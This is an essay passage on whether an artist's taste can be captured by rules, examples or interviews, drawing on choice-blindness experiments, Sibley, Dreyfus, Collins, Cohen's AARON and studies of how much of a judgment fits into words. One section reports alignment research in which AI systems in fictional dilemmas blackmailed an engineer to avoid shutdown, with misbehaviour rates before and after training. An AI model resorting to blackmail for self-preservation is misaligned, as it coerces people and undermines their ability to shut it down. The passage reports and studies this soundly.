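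Asking about feelings instead of reasons may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which focusing on how they felt about something, without trying to explain it, did not disrupt people's preferences in the same way. An interviewer could ask a painter what she feels in front of a print, or where her eye goes, without asking why she likes it. It also matters whether the ratings come before the interview. Abe and colleagues collected nearly all their ratings first, so the system's training data came from people who had not yet explained anything.

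### Reasons for choices nobody made

People may also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

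People noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26%. Switches between faces that looked very different were no easier to detect than switches between similar ones. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. Some named features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

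The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not only faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. They then tried their choice again after the experimenters had secretly swapped it for the other one. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

An interviewer evidently can't use a painter's confidence to tell a real reason from an invented one, but the face experiment doesn't show that all reasons are invented. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. One, for instance, praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Many other explanations were too general to be about either face in particular. They were also short, averaging well under 50 characters, and concerned strangers whom the participants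 had no cause to remember. A painter choosing among her own prints would probably notice a switch. An engineer could check by occasionally handing her a rejected print as if she had chosen it and seeing whether she defended it.

### Reasons as guesses to check

An engineer can use an explanation without believing it. The Tokyo system used a person's interview answers only to suggest features, then checked each feature against that person's ratings. If the woman who praised empty places had given them ordinary marks, the program should have dropped the feature or given it little weight. This is the best reply to the psychologists, because a false reason then wastes only a little computing time. The old expert systems often accepted the expert's rule without this check.

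But the check has to be strict enough, and the one in Tokyo was lenient at first. The program accepted any description whose correlation with the person's ratings was at least 0.1 in either direction. With about 200 photographs, a description unrelated to the person's taste will pass that test by chance about 15% of the time. Claude was also looking at the photographs with the largest errors when it wrote the descriptions, so it could easily propose one that fitted only those few. Later steps removed some of these descriptions, but the rest may help explain why the descriptions as a whole did so poorly without the image network.

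Checking against ratings also can't reveal a reason that nobody thought of. Abe and colleagues accept that people may be unable to put some preferences into words, and suggest that a system might need other information about the person, such as bodily reactions.

### Teaching a model with reasons

Explanations might also help when a developer trains a model to make its own choices. A set of examples can have several things in common, and a reason can help show which of them matter. Anthropic applies this idea to how its Claude models behave. The constitution it published in January 2026 replaced an earlier list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

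Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training examples with and without reasons. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system working on its own could achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI system behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The AI system did the right thing in both sets, but the new responses explained why more often. Training on the best version of the new set lowered the rate to about 3%.

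In a third kind of training material, a person rather than the AI system faced the ethical problem. The person asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a separate, broader set of checks. Training on cases like the test had improved the test results but not the model's behavior on those checks.

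These effects are large, but they can't be credited to the reasons alone. The instructions that encouraged discussion of values also told the model to be open, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people, so the new responses probably differed in several ways. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. That step may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

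Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, in which the narrator could explain why a character acted as it did. In one set of tests, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In May 2026 Anthropic published a related method, model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the content of a written standard before its usual alignment training. The company found that teaching the standard first improved how the model applied its alignment training to new situations.

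Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, so a model can apparently learn a standard partly as information about somebody else. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research on the inner workings of Anthropic's models, and was writing about much newer models than those in the May experiments. The two accounts are compatible, since explanations may carry over to new situations better than bare examples but still not carry over well.

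All this work concerns conduct and applies only partly to taste. When Anthropic writes that Claude should be honest and explains why, it is setting the standard, so it can't be misreporting some other standard that it really holds. A painter who says she likes soft edges is describing preferences she already has, and the poster and face experiments show how such descriptions go wrong. Training a model thoroughly on a wrong description would make it consistently wrong. Tests of conduct are also easier to score, because almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't blackmail an engineer.

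Using reasons to clarify what an example shows may carry over to teaching taste. A painter might reject a print for its colour, its edges or its resemblance to last year's work, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. If she says "too much like last year's", and that is the real reason, a model trained on her explanation as well has fewer possibilities to rule out and may need fewer examples.

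An experiment could test this by training three copies of a model on the same few hundred choices by one painter. The first copy would get only the choices, the second would also get her reasons, and the third would get reasons written by a non-expert who had seen her choices. She would then judge the copies' selections from a new series of her prints without knowing which copy had made them. The third copy is needed because Burton and colleagues found that non-experts can produce plausible rules from common sense alone. If the third copy did as well as the second, any advantage over the first would have come from having explanations of some kind, rather than from the painter's own account of her taste.

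## The case that taste cannot be handed over

Rules, examples and interviews have each put part of somebody's taste into a program. Engineers tend to see the rest as work they haven't done yet. Some philosophers and sociologists think better methods will never supply it, though they disagree about why. Harold Cohen, who spent more than forty years writing his own judgment into a program, partly agreed with them.

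### No list is long enough

The oldest argument starts with Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 gave two conditions for a judgment of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that the judgment is subjective, because it rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and universal, roughly in that the person judging expects everyone else to agree. If the judgment rests on a feeling, a description can't settle it. Someone who reads that a vase is tall, pale and slightly curved still has to look at it to find out whether it pleases him.

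Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, made a related argument about words. He set personal liking aside and considered terms such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", which people can apply only if they have some sensitivity to such qualities. In outline:

1. Whether a picture is delicate depends on features that anyone with normal eyesight can point out, such as its colours and lines.
2. What each feature contributes depends on the features around it, so one that makes a picture delicate can spoil another picture.
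3. Therefore no set of such features guarantees that a picture is delicate.
4. A rule that a person without taste could apply has to refer to features of this kind.
5. Therefore no such rule can replace looking at the picture.

Sibley's example is a pale colour. Suppose a patch of pale pink is largely what makes one picture delicate. A critic may point to exactly the same pink in another picture and say that the picture would be delicate without it. A more precise name for the shade wouldn't explain the difference, because the shade is the same in both.

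Many ordinary words have no strict definition either, but Sibley thought that enough facts could still establish that they apply. Being good at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and after enough facts of this kind nobody can reasonably deny that the person is intelligent. No number of facts about a picture can establish that it is delicate in the same way, because pale colours, slim shapes and gentle curves are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones.

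Sibley did accept that descriptions can rule a quality out. If a painting has only one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground, it can't be garish. This leaves some room for written rules, since many of the rules in a generator exclude things. AARON's rules could prevent most bad pictures, even though the program could not pick the best of the ones it made.

Sibley's first premise, that delicacy depends on what is visible, makes his argument hard to use against machine learning. If the premise is true, two identical pictures must be either both delicate or both not. So some function maps the whole image to the right answer, even if nobody can write it as a list of conditions.

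A small example shows how this differs from a list. Let *p* be 1 if a picture contains the pink patch and 0 if it doesn't. Let *s* be 1 if the surrounding colours are pale and −1 if they are dark. Suppose the patch adds two points of delicacy among pale colours and removes two among dark ones. If both kinds of picture are equally common, the best fixed score for the patch is 0, which is wrong whenever the patch appears, while the formula 2 × *p* × *s* gives the correct score for every picture.

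Sibley would probably reply that some third feature could upset this formula, and then a fourth. But a neural network can combine thousands of measurements of an image, and nobody has to name them. Even if the right function exists, a few hundred ratings may not be enough to find it. Still, the network trained on Andy Lomas's ratings came close to his scores on pictures outside its training set, so a good approximation was possible for one artist and one kind of form.

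Sibley anticipated something like this when he imagined a man who cannot see delicacy, but who observes carefully, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. Such a man "has not seen, but guessed" that a thing is delicate. Other people could easily deceive him, and a slight change in the object could ruin his calculations without warning. He would also have no more reason to choose tasteful things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. David Salle may have had a similar distinction in mind when he said that the machine has no taste. A painter who only wants help sorting her prints can ignore the distinction between seeing and guessing, but she should care about slight changes in the prints because, if Sibley is right, that is when the program will fail.

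Sibley did think that taste can be taught. Critics get other people to see what they see by pointing, comparing, repeating themselves and sometimes sweeping an arm. Parents teach children in much the same way. He thought this works only because children already have the right kind of responses. They skip or clap to music before anyone tells them that it is jolly. His argument therefore supports only the claim that nobody can pass on taste as a set of rules to someone who lacks such responses.

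### Rules that experts make up afterwards

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, attacked written rules by describing how experts work:

1. Beginners follow rules, but experts have met so many cases that they respond to a situation as a whole.
2. An expert who has to give an engineer some rules therefore reconstructs them, because he wasn't using any.
3. A program that applies the reconstructed rules is in the position of a beginner who has learned them.
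4. Therefore it won't perform as well as the expert.

The geologist who recognised Shap granite before he had mentioned most of its minerals fits the second premise. So does a drawing class that Cohen describes in *The Material of Symbols* (1976). The students joined up dots that their classmates had placed on paper, and Cohen asked them to write down the rules they had followed. They all gave the same three: if you can see an image in the dots, draw a line around it; if you can't, draw closed shapes anyway; and if neither works, fake it.

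Cohen then examined the 34 drawings, each with 100 to 200 dots, and found only five dots in total where more than three lines met. The students also avoided letting lines cross, and the few who had crossed them reported a strong feeling of having done something wrong. Their written rules mentioned neither restriction, and they were a little resentful of the idea that they had followed rules at all.

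The class supports the second premise but casts doubt on the conclusion. The students' own rules were incomplete, but Cohen could state others that described the drawings very well. A patient observer may therefore be able to write rules that the person drawing could not. Dreyfus could reply that these were beginners, and that an expert's work would have been harder to describe. The rules also soon stopped being accurate. After the class discussed how many lines met at a dot, the students began to draw much more varied junctions.

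The main reply to Dreyfus is that a program need not work as the expert does, and chess is the best-known case. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Dreyfus thought grandmasters see the board as a whole, while the programs of the day searched through possible moves and replies. The number of possibilities grows very quickly. If each player always had 30 moves to choose from, there would be 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million ways to play the next six.

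Although no computer could search to the end of a game, faster machines could beat any human player by looking a little further ahead and estimating how strong each position was. Collins says this took everyone by surprise. He thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he appears, because Dreyfus was relying on what people then knew about human and computer players.

AARON's colour algorithm is a similar case in art. Cohen said no human colourist could work effectively the way it did, yet he preferred its results to those of rules modelled on a painter's reasoning. The philosopher Alva Noë objected that a computer cannot paint because it has no vision. According to Sundararajan, Cohen answered that AARON could plan a colour scheme without seeing it.

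This reply is weaker for taste than for chess. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules determine who has won. Nobody can judge millions of pictures on one painter's behalf, so a program has only a few hundred or a few thousand of her verdicts to work from. Two methods may reproduce all of those verdicts and still give different results for the next picture.

Dreyfus's description of experts also supports training a model on examples. Someone who has met thousands of cases and responds to the whole situation sounds more like a neural network than a book of rules. Collins, too, finds that newer chess programs learn a bit more like people do. The argument therefore counts against written rules, and against interviews meant to produce them, but it gives little reason to doubt that a network could learn from a painter's choices.

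### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades studying how scientists acquire expertise, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper about AI-generated science, adopts his terms.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of circumstances, such as nobody asking for it or the people who have it not realising that others lack it. Much of what chick sexers knew was of this kind, since an expert could circle the right spot once someone asked him to. Cohen's maxim about light and dark was too, since he had taught it for years before he thought of using it in AARON. A trained model can acquire such knowledge if someone states it or if it shows in the examples.

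Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in a cyclist's balance or a painter's control of a loaded brush. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that an outsider can explain the cyclist's balance exactly, even though the cyclist can't. A program that makes pictures needs some substitute for this knowledge, such as the steering rules that gave AARON its freehand line. A program that only judges finished pictures may need less of this knowledge. A painter may recognise a hesitant stroke because her own hand has hesitated, but the hesitation is also visible on the canvas, so a model can learn what it looks like.

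A machine can have knowledge that nobody has put into words. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that still cause its behaviour. That definition is about how a system stores knowledge, while Collins's main objection is about where the knowledge comes from.

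He thinks that collective tacit knowledge belongs to groups, and that individuals have it only because they live among the people who share it. Collins writes mostly about scientists, but his account extends to art as follows:

1. Some knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group changes.
2. People acquire this knowledge, and keep it up to date, by taking part in the group's life.
3. An artist's taste includes such knowledge, because whether a picture looks fresh or stale depends on what other people are making and saying.
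4. A trained model takes no part in the group's life and has only a record of its past judgments.
5. Therefore a model can't keep this part of an artist's taste, even if it had it on the day its training ended.

Collins compares a person in a society to a thermometer in a liquid, because a person's fluency depends on the people around him just as the reading depends on the liquid. Members of a group also know when it is all right to break one of its rules, which they could not learn from a list of the rules. Suppose deliberately clumsy drawing looks bold to painters one year and lazy five years later. Painters pick up the change without being told, from what their friends praise, copy or stop mentioning. A painter who moved away and lost touch would keep her old standard.

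Collins now thinks this rules out machines less firmly than it once did. The expert systems of the 1980s described a group's knowledge from outside. Language models are immersed in a group's language in a way he considers much closer to human socialisation, and they can keep up with change by learning from the internet. His own theory of expertise gives such immersion considerable weight. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) argues that people can sometimes acquire a group's understanding from its spoken language alone, and gives the example of people whose disabilities keep them from joining in its practices. A model that had absorbed enough conversation among painters might then understand a good deal about painting without ever having painted.

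In his 2024 paper, Collins still thought that language models lacked the early childhood in which people learn a language and a moral code together from their families. Developers have to supply the moral code afterwards. He allowed that future systems might get an equivalent upbringing. In slides for a lecture, Collins said more generally that a computer has to become part of social life before it can perform as people do.

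Some recent evidence fits his account. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model received only the labelled texts and tried to write an instruction that would reproduce the labels. The researchers then tested the new instruction on other texts. They did this for about 1,200 concepts and projected how the results would change with more capable models. Even those models seemed likely to fail on concepts that depend on identity and an awareness of social groups, such as "comic voice", and examples gave little help. Yet people agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts the models failed on.

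That is roughly what Collins would predict. But the experiment tested whether one model could pass a concept to another through texts. A model that fails at this might still learn from a painter's choices among pictures what looks stale to her.

The best reply to the fourth premise is that a painter can keep supplying new choices. Her standard shifts as she goes to exhibitions and argues with her friends, and the shift shows in the prints she keeps. A model trained on her choices every month will reflect those changes without being part of any group. But it stays up to date only while she continues to judge, so she has not fully handed over her taste.

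Botto may come closest to membership, because its voters correct it every week and its pictures affect what they see next. Collins, however, warns that language models may end up socialising people to align with them. If painters started to judge pictures by their models' standards, the models would appear to have good taste.

### Changing the criteria

Cohen's objection came from watching children draw. In 1976 he asked seven-year-old twins, Karin and Sherry, to make pictures by joining dots. They immediately began to test the rules. One asked if she could leave some dots unused, and the other asked if a dot could be an eye. Karin later found a way to sign her name that suited the game. But AARON, in Cohen's words, "plays the legal moves in the current game" and never develops a new one.

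By 1999 he was describing this as the difference between a rule and the criterion behind it, in a paper that his son Paul Cohen quotes in Right Click Save. A rule tells a program what to do, and a criterion is the reason for having the rule. When AARON's figures stood on one another's feet, the program had correctly followed its rule of putting each thing where there was space. Cohen saw that the pictures were wrong because he wanted viewers to believe in the scene, and nothing in the program represented that wish. His argument can be set out like this:

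1. A program applies rules. An artist also applies rules, but revises the criteria behind them as the work goes on.
2. This revising is part of the artist's taste.
3. A program may rewrite its own rules, but only to satisfy criteria that came from somebody else.
4. Therefore an artist can hand over at most the taste of a particular time, without the ability to develop it.

Cohen's career supports the second premise. In 2010 he began to paint over pictures that still met the standards he held when he wrote the algorithm that coloured them. But most people who use a program to sort pictures don't need its taste to change as Cohen's did. A painter choosing prints for next month's exhibition would be happy with a good copy of their current taste.

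Cohen wrote in 1976 that the third premise described limits of AARON as it stood, not of programs in general. In *On the Modelling of Creative Behavior* (1981), he considered broad design specifications for a program that would behave creatively. But in his 2009 talk he said that computers would not become autonomously creative through power alone, and that any progress would probably come from long collaboration between a program and its programmer. The 1976 paper had already called it a "Sci-Fi fantasy" to hope to put an artist's genius on tape and flood the world with new work after his death.

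Paul Cohen points out that programs already write, test and modify other programs. But as far as he knows, nobody has built one that develops its own criteria, as his father wanted, though he wouldn't bet against it happening. People still guide art-making programs by programming them, prompting them or voting on their pictures.

A language model can easily write and revise criteria, but that alone does not meet the demand. Although the system in the Tokyo study and Botto's newer evaluator both work with written criteria, they rely on measures that people supplied. People's ratings decided which of the Tokyo system's descriptions were kept, and Botto still compares its pictures with earlier ones and the votes they received. In Cohen's terms, these programs are revising rules, even though the rules are written as criteria.

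If an engineer removed the outside measure and told a model to rewrite its standards after every hundred pictures, without saying how, the standards would change, but they might do so without any direction. Cohen wanted each change to come from what the artist had discovered by making the work, and to affect the work that followed. An experiment could test for this with two copies of the model. The first would revise its standards after studying its own pictures. The second would be given the first copy's revisions, which would not be based on the second copy's pictures. If critics who didn't know which copy had made which series saw as much development in the second copy's pictures as in the first's, the first copy's study of its own pictures would have contributed nothing they could see.

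A program that passed this test would meet much of Cohen's demand, but it would no longer be a copy of anyone's taste, because its criteria would develop from its own pictures rather than the painter's. A program that never revised its criteria would keep the taste she had when she trained it, but her taste would eventually change. To match her new taste without her help, the program would have to revise its criteria as she revises hers. The only direct evidence of how she does that is the history of her choices, and even a long career may contain only a few changes as large as the one that sent Cohen back to his paints.

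### Where the four views part

People who hold the four views could settle much of their disagreement by answering two questions. The first is how much of a judgment cannot be put into words. Sibley's argument shows that no list of features can guarantee that a picture is delicate, but a list could still give the right answer 95 times out of 100. If stated criteria predict nearly all of a painter's choices, she can teach the machine by writing rules or answering an interviewer's questions, and the remainder will matter mainly to philosophers. If the criteria miss a large part of her choices, she will have to teach by example.

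A copied taste may also become unreliable once a machine acts on it. Sibley's guesser judged things that other people had made, and none were designed to exploit his mistakes. A generator that searches for the highest scores will try many slight changes and keep those its evaluator overrates along with those that are really better. The evaluator might therefore agree with a painter about almost every picture she has made and still lead the generator to pictures she would throw away.

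## How much of a judgment can be put into words

The best evidence on how much of a judgment people can put into words comes from Spangher and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used 317 million judgments that people had already made, such as editors putting articles on homepages, reviewers accepting papers and readers upvoting jokes. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as the number of likes on a post. All the works are texts, so the results apply to a painter's prints only by analogy.

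### Three ways to predict a vote

One of the study's 42 tasks uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The aim is to predict which stories got many votes:

1. Language models compare popular and unpopular stories and propose criteria that might explain the difference. They then look at stories that the criteria got wrong and propose more.
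2. A language model turns each criterion into a program. A program can't tell whether a plot builds, but it can make a rough estimate from the paragraphing and the density of verbs.
3. Another language model reads each story and scores it on the written criteria, such as whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
4. The researchers train three predictors on the votes. One uses only the programs' results, one also uses the scores on the written criteria, and the full model reads the story itself.

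The full model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. The researchers also trained a version that takes the criteria scores as input along with the story, and they report whichever did better.

Each predictor's score, called the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. The programs scored 0.609, the criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulability gap is the full model's score minus the criteria's, here 0.127.

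To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues work out how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria can match:

share in words = (criteria − 0.5) / (full model − 0.5) = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives 37% for the programs alone.

A criterion counts as stated in words here if a language model can apply it, which is a generous standard. One of the strongest criteria for stories was "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and applying it requires an ear for rhythm. Sibley argued about rules that a person without taste could apply, so he would hardly have counted this criterion. The programs' 37% is closer to what he had in mind.

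### Cues unrelated to quality

A trained model will use anything that predicts votes, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues removed some of these cues before training, for instance by deleting signatures and web links. For thirteen tasks they also listed the cues that remained and subtracted the part of the full model's output that those cues could predict. For the stories, subtracting the part predicted by 70 cues lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737. The share of the judgment that can be put into words then rises to 0.165/0.237, or about 70%.

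Another way to correct for the cues is to add them to the criteria as well. That raised the criteria's score on stories from 0.67 to 0.69, which makes the share about 65%.

The paper's headline figures use the full model's score before the subtraction. They put the share in words at 85% or more for coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and at 61% to 85% for humour, fiction and peer review. The correction makes a large difference to some of the individual tasks behind them:

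| Judgment | Criteria | Full model | Share in words | Full model, corrected | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% | 0.737 | 70% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | 0.773 | 82% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% | 0.654 | no gap left |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% | 0.641 | no gap left |

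In ten of the thirteen tasks, the corrected model did no better than the criteria. Spangher and colleagues argue that this is not evidence against a gap, because the subtraction also removes real quality that goes with a cue. A longer story, for example, may also be better. The comparison also corrects only the full model, although the criteria may depend on some of the same cues.

They have a point, and their list of cues for stories supports it. The cues most strongly linked to votes were short, broken-up paragraphs, blank lines and the punctuation of dialogue. For readers who like spare, fast-moving dialogue, subtracting these cues as irrelevant would remove part of their taste. But the uncorrected score is surely too high, since the full model can learn from cues that really are irrelevant. The true share for stories probably lies between the two figures.

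### Fields, experts and crowds

The gaps were largest in peer review and fiction, where criteria matched about 61% of the full model's advantage on average. In the other fields, the average ranged from 85% for humour to 89% for press releases. The kind of work may matter more than the field. When people judged a whole composition, such as a story or a paper, the gap averaged 30% of the full model's advantage, compared with 13% when they judged an answer to a question or a response to a proposal. Spangher and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. If it holds, we should expect the larger gap for a painter's prints, since they are also whole compositions.

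Criteria typically matched about 85% of the full model's advantage on humour, which the researchers had expected to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs could match only about 30%. Among the best criteria for jokes were misdirection followed by a reveal, which comedy writers teach, and how likely people are to share the joke. Shareability hardly explains what is funny, since a language model that scores it is predicting how popular the joke will be, which is almost the predictor's own task. Jokes are also short, and among the tasks based on crowd votes, longer texts tended to have larger gaps.

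Choices by experts were easier to put into words than votes by crowds. In peer review, criteria matched 64% of the full model's advantage for a conference's choice of highlighted papers and 58% for citation counts. Experts may choose in ways that are easier to state because they have to defend their choices. The gap between the criteria and the full model also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, which would fit Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to groups. But Spangher and colleagues caution in an appendix that the number of people mostly reflects the kind of decision, so it adds little separate evidence.

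The most striking contrast is in fiction, where the criteria did as well as the full model on an expert's annual list of the best very short stories, scoring 0.605 against 0.593. This result is weak because neither score was much better than guessing and there were only 1,568 stories to learn from. The full model may have had too few examples to find what the criteria missed.

### Criteria nobody has found yet

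A gap could also mean that the researchers missed some good criteria. To estimate how much, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the traps keep catching familiar species, few are probably left. If half the catch is new, there are many more to find. Applied to criteria, the estimate is:

possible further gain = gain from the last round × new / (1 − new)

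Here "new" is the fraction of the last round's proposals that nobody had made before. If the last round raised the score by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most about 0.006 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.004. The researchers checked this method by cutting earlier searches short at 30 points and comparing the estimate with what each search went on to find. The actual gain never exceeded the estimate.

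For stories, the search for criteria seems close to finished. The score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and a fitted curve levels off at 0.668. But this estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first and could in principle find them all. The search would miss any criteria that all its sources leave out. Language models proposed many of the criteria, and the rest came from published rubrics, professional guides and community rules. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study.

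One humour task shows how much the search for criteria can matter. The task was to predict which audience tweets on a theme the writers of a comedy show had picked as their favourites. The first set of criteria scored only 0.529, against 0.732 for the full model. After several rounds of searching, the criteria reached 0.703. The share of the judgment captured in words rose from about an eighth to seven eighths, although the writers' taste was the same throughout. Only twelve tasks had a search of this kind, so the gap between the criteria and the full model may be overestimated for some of the others.

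Even where there was a search, it sometimes ended too early to settle the matter. For the conference highlights, the possible further gain of 0.086 would lift the criteria from 0.589 to 0.675, above the full model's 0.639. For citations, the possible gain was more than 0.05, enough to close the gap that remained after correction. For paper acceptance, the correction had already closed the gap. The large gap in peer review is therefore much less certain than the one for stories.

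Clearer wording or a more capable judge might also improve the criteria's score. On the tasks where the researchers tested this, rewording added at most 0.05 and a projected ideal judge at most 0.031. If both gains applied in full to stories, the criteria would reach 0.746, still below the full model's 0.792 but above its corrected 0.737. Spangher and colleagues also tested whether one language model could pass a criterion on to another. This already worked for 321 of 1,270 criteria, and for 884 it was still improving as models became more capable. The other 65 seemed to have reached a limit. Better models may therefore apply many criteria more accurately than the judges in the main study did.

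But a better full model could widen the gap again. On two tasks, its score rose by about 0.03 each time the training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. A larger run on the stories improved at the same rate. One more doubling would raise the score on stories to about 0.82 and lower the share of the judgment that can be put into words to about 51%. Given these doubts, I would put that share between half and three quarters for crowd-rated stories.

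### What the criteria missed

For each task, two annotators took 50 texts that the full model rated highly but the criteria did not, and compared them with texts on which the model and the criteria agreed more closely. In 62% of the first group, they found a quality of the writing itself, most often clarity or a twist. In 22%, they found a quality that depended on other texts, usually novelty.

The qualities that make up this gap all have ordinary names. The annotators could spot a fresh idea and call it fresh, but they often found it hard to say more. The researchers tried several ways of naming what the full model had picked up, including using the annotators' observations, and none closed more than 0.025 of any gap. A language model told to look for surprise may still fail to recognise a surprising story.

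Novelty is hard to judge for the simpler reason that the judge has to know what came before. Spangher and colleagues tested this by supplementing the criteria for each text with how well the most similar texts in the training data had done. This raised the score for predicting citations from 0.627 to 0.746, which closed 46% of the gap without adding any criteria. The same method closed only 12% of the gap for stories and none of it for jokes.

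A painter may reject a print as "too much like last year's". The reason is easy to state, but a model can't apply it without last year's prints. Some of what looks like unstated taste may therefore be a stated standard combined with a long memory of earlier work.

### A crowd's taste and one person's

The study's main limitation here is that it measures the taste a group shares and doesn't separate personal preference from noise. Suppose half the readers on the forum love stories in the present tense and the other half dislike them. Any of these readers could state their preference in a sentence, but the two halves cancel out in the vote totals, so neither the criteria nor the full model can capture it. The 57% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of her own taste a single reader could explain.

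One result suggests that a person's taste might be easier to put into words than a crowd's. Researchers tried to predict which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit communities about fiction and books. With one set of weights for all four communities, the criteria scored 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each community, they scored between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the apparent gap came from the communities disagreeing about which criteria matter. If individuals disagree in the same way, separate weights for each person might close more of the gap. But separate weights for each genre barely changed the gap for story votes.

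The task closest to one person's taste is the Style Invitational, a humour contest in which a single columnist picks the winners. The verbal criteria scored 0.601 and the full model 0.624, so the criteria captured about 81% of the full model's improvement over guessing. But that improvement was small, even with 9,637 entries. Both predictors may have missed much of the columnist's taste, or the columnist may have chosen inconsistently.

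A painter would face this problem in a worse form, because the largest run on the stories used 76,867 texts and she might supply a few hundred choices. With so few, a model trained directly on her choices might do no better than her stated criteria. The measured gap would then be zero, however much of her taste she couldn't explain. (The Tokyo study did measure individuals, and there an image network predicted ratings somewhat better than described features did.)

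### Do current models match the experts?

How much of a judgment can be put into words depends heavily on the test. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, a set of 250 pairs of posters, logos, books, technical designs and similar work. Three experts chose the better-made item in each pair. Five AI models then judged the same pairs and agreed with the experts on between 94.8% and 97.2% of them.

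Those scores mostly show that the pairs were easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250, and all five models got every book, brand and technology pair right. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored from about 84% to 91%. A rule that dropped pairs with less than 60% agreement could not have removed any, because when three experts choose between two options, at least two must agree.

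Wu and colleagues are frank about these problems and present the paper mainly as a guide to finding them. In the original files, the better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored about as well as the models. Words in the filenames revealed the answer in 91.2% of the pairs. The researchers shuffled the order before they tested the models, and they recommend removing the filename clues in future rounds.

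TasteBench separates taste from popularity only in how the experts made its answer key. They saw no figures for clicks or followers and were told to ignore how widely an item had spread. But the researchers did not measure how well popularity predicts the experts' choices, leaving that comparison for later. If the better item was also the more popular one in 240 of the 250 pairs, a model that always chose the more popular item would score 96%. A test of taste needs plenty of pairs in which the better item is the less popular one.

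In a harder test, reported in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers in two groups of five compared graphic designs that four image models had made from the same brief. They judged nine qualities, including typography and colour harmony. Nine existing AI systems agreed with the majority of the designers on 49.9% to 54.3% of the pairs, where guessing gives 50%. One of these systems, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 53.9%, compared with 94.8% on TasteBench.

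The designers often disagreed too. The rank correlations that Zhu and colleagues report imply that two designers put a pair in the same order about 61% of the time when they judged whether the text followed the brief, but only about 55% of the time when they judged colour harmony. Cohen had also found colour difficult, and much harder to write rules for than overlapping limbs.

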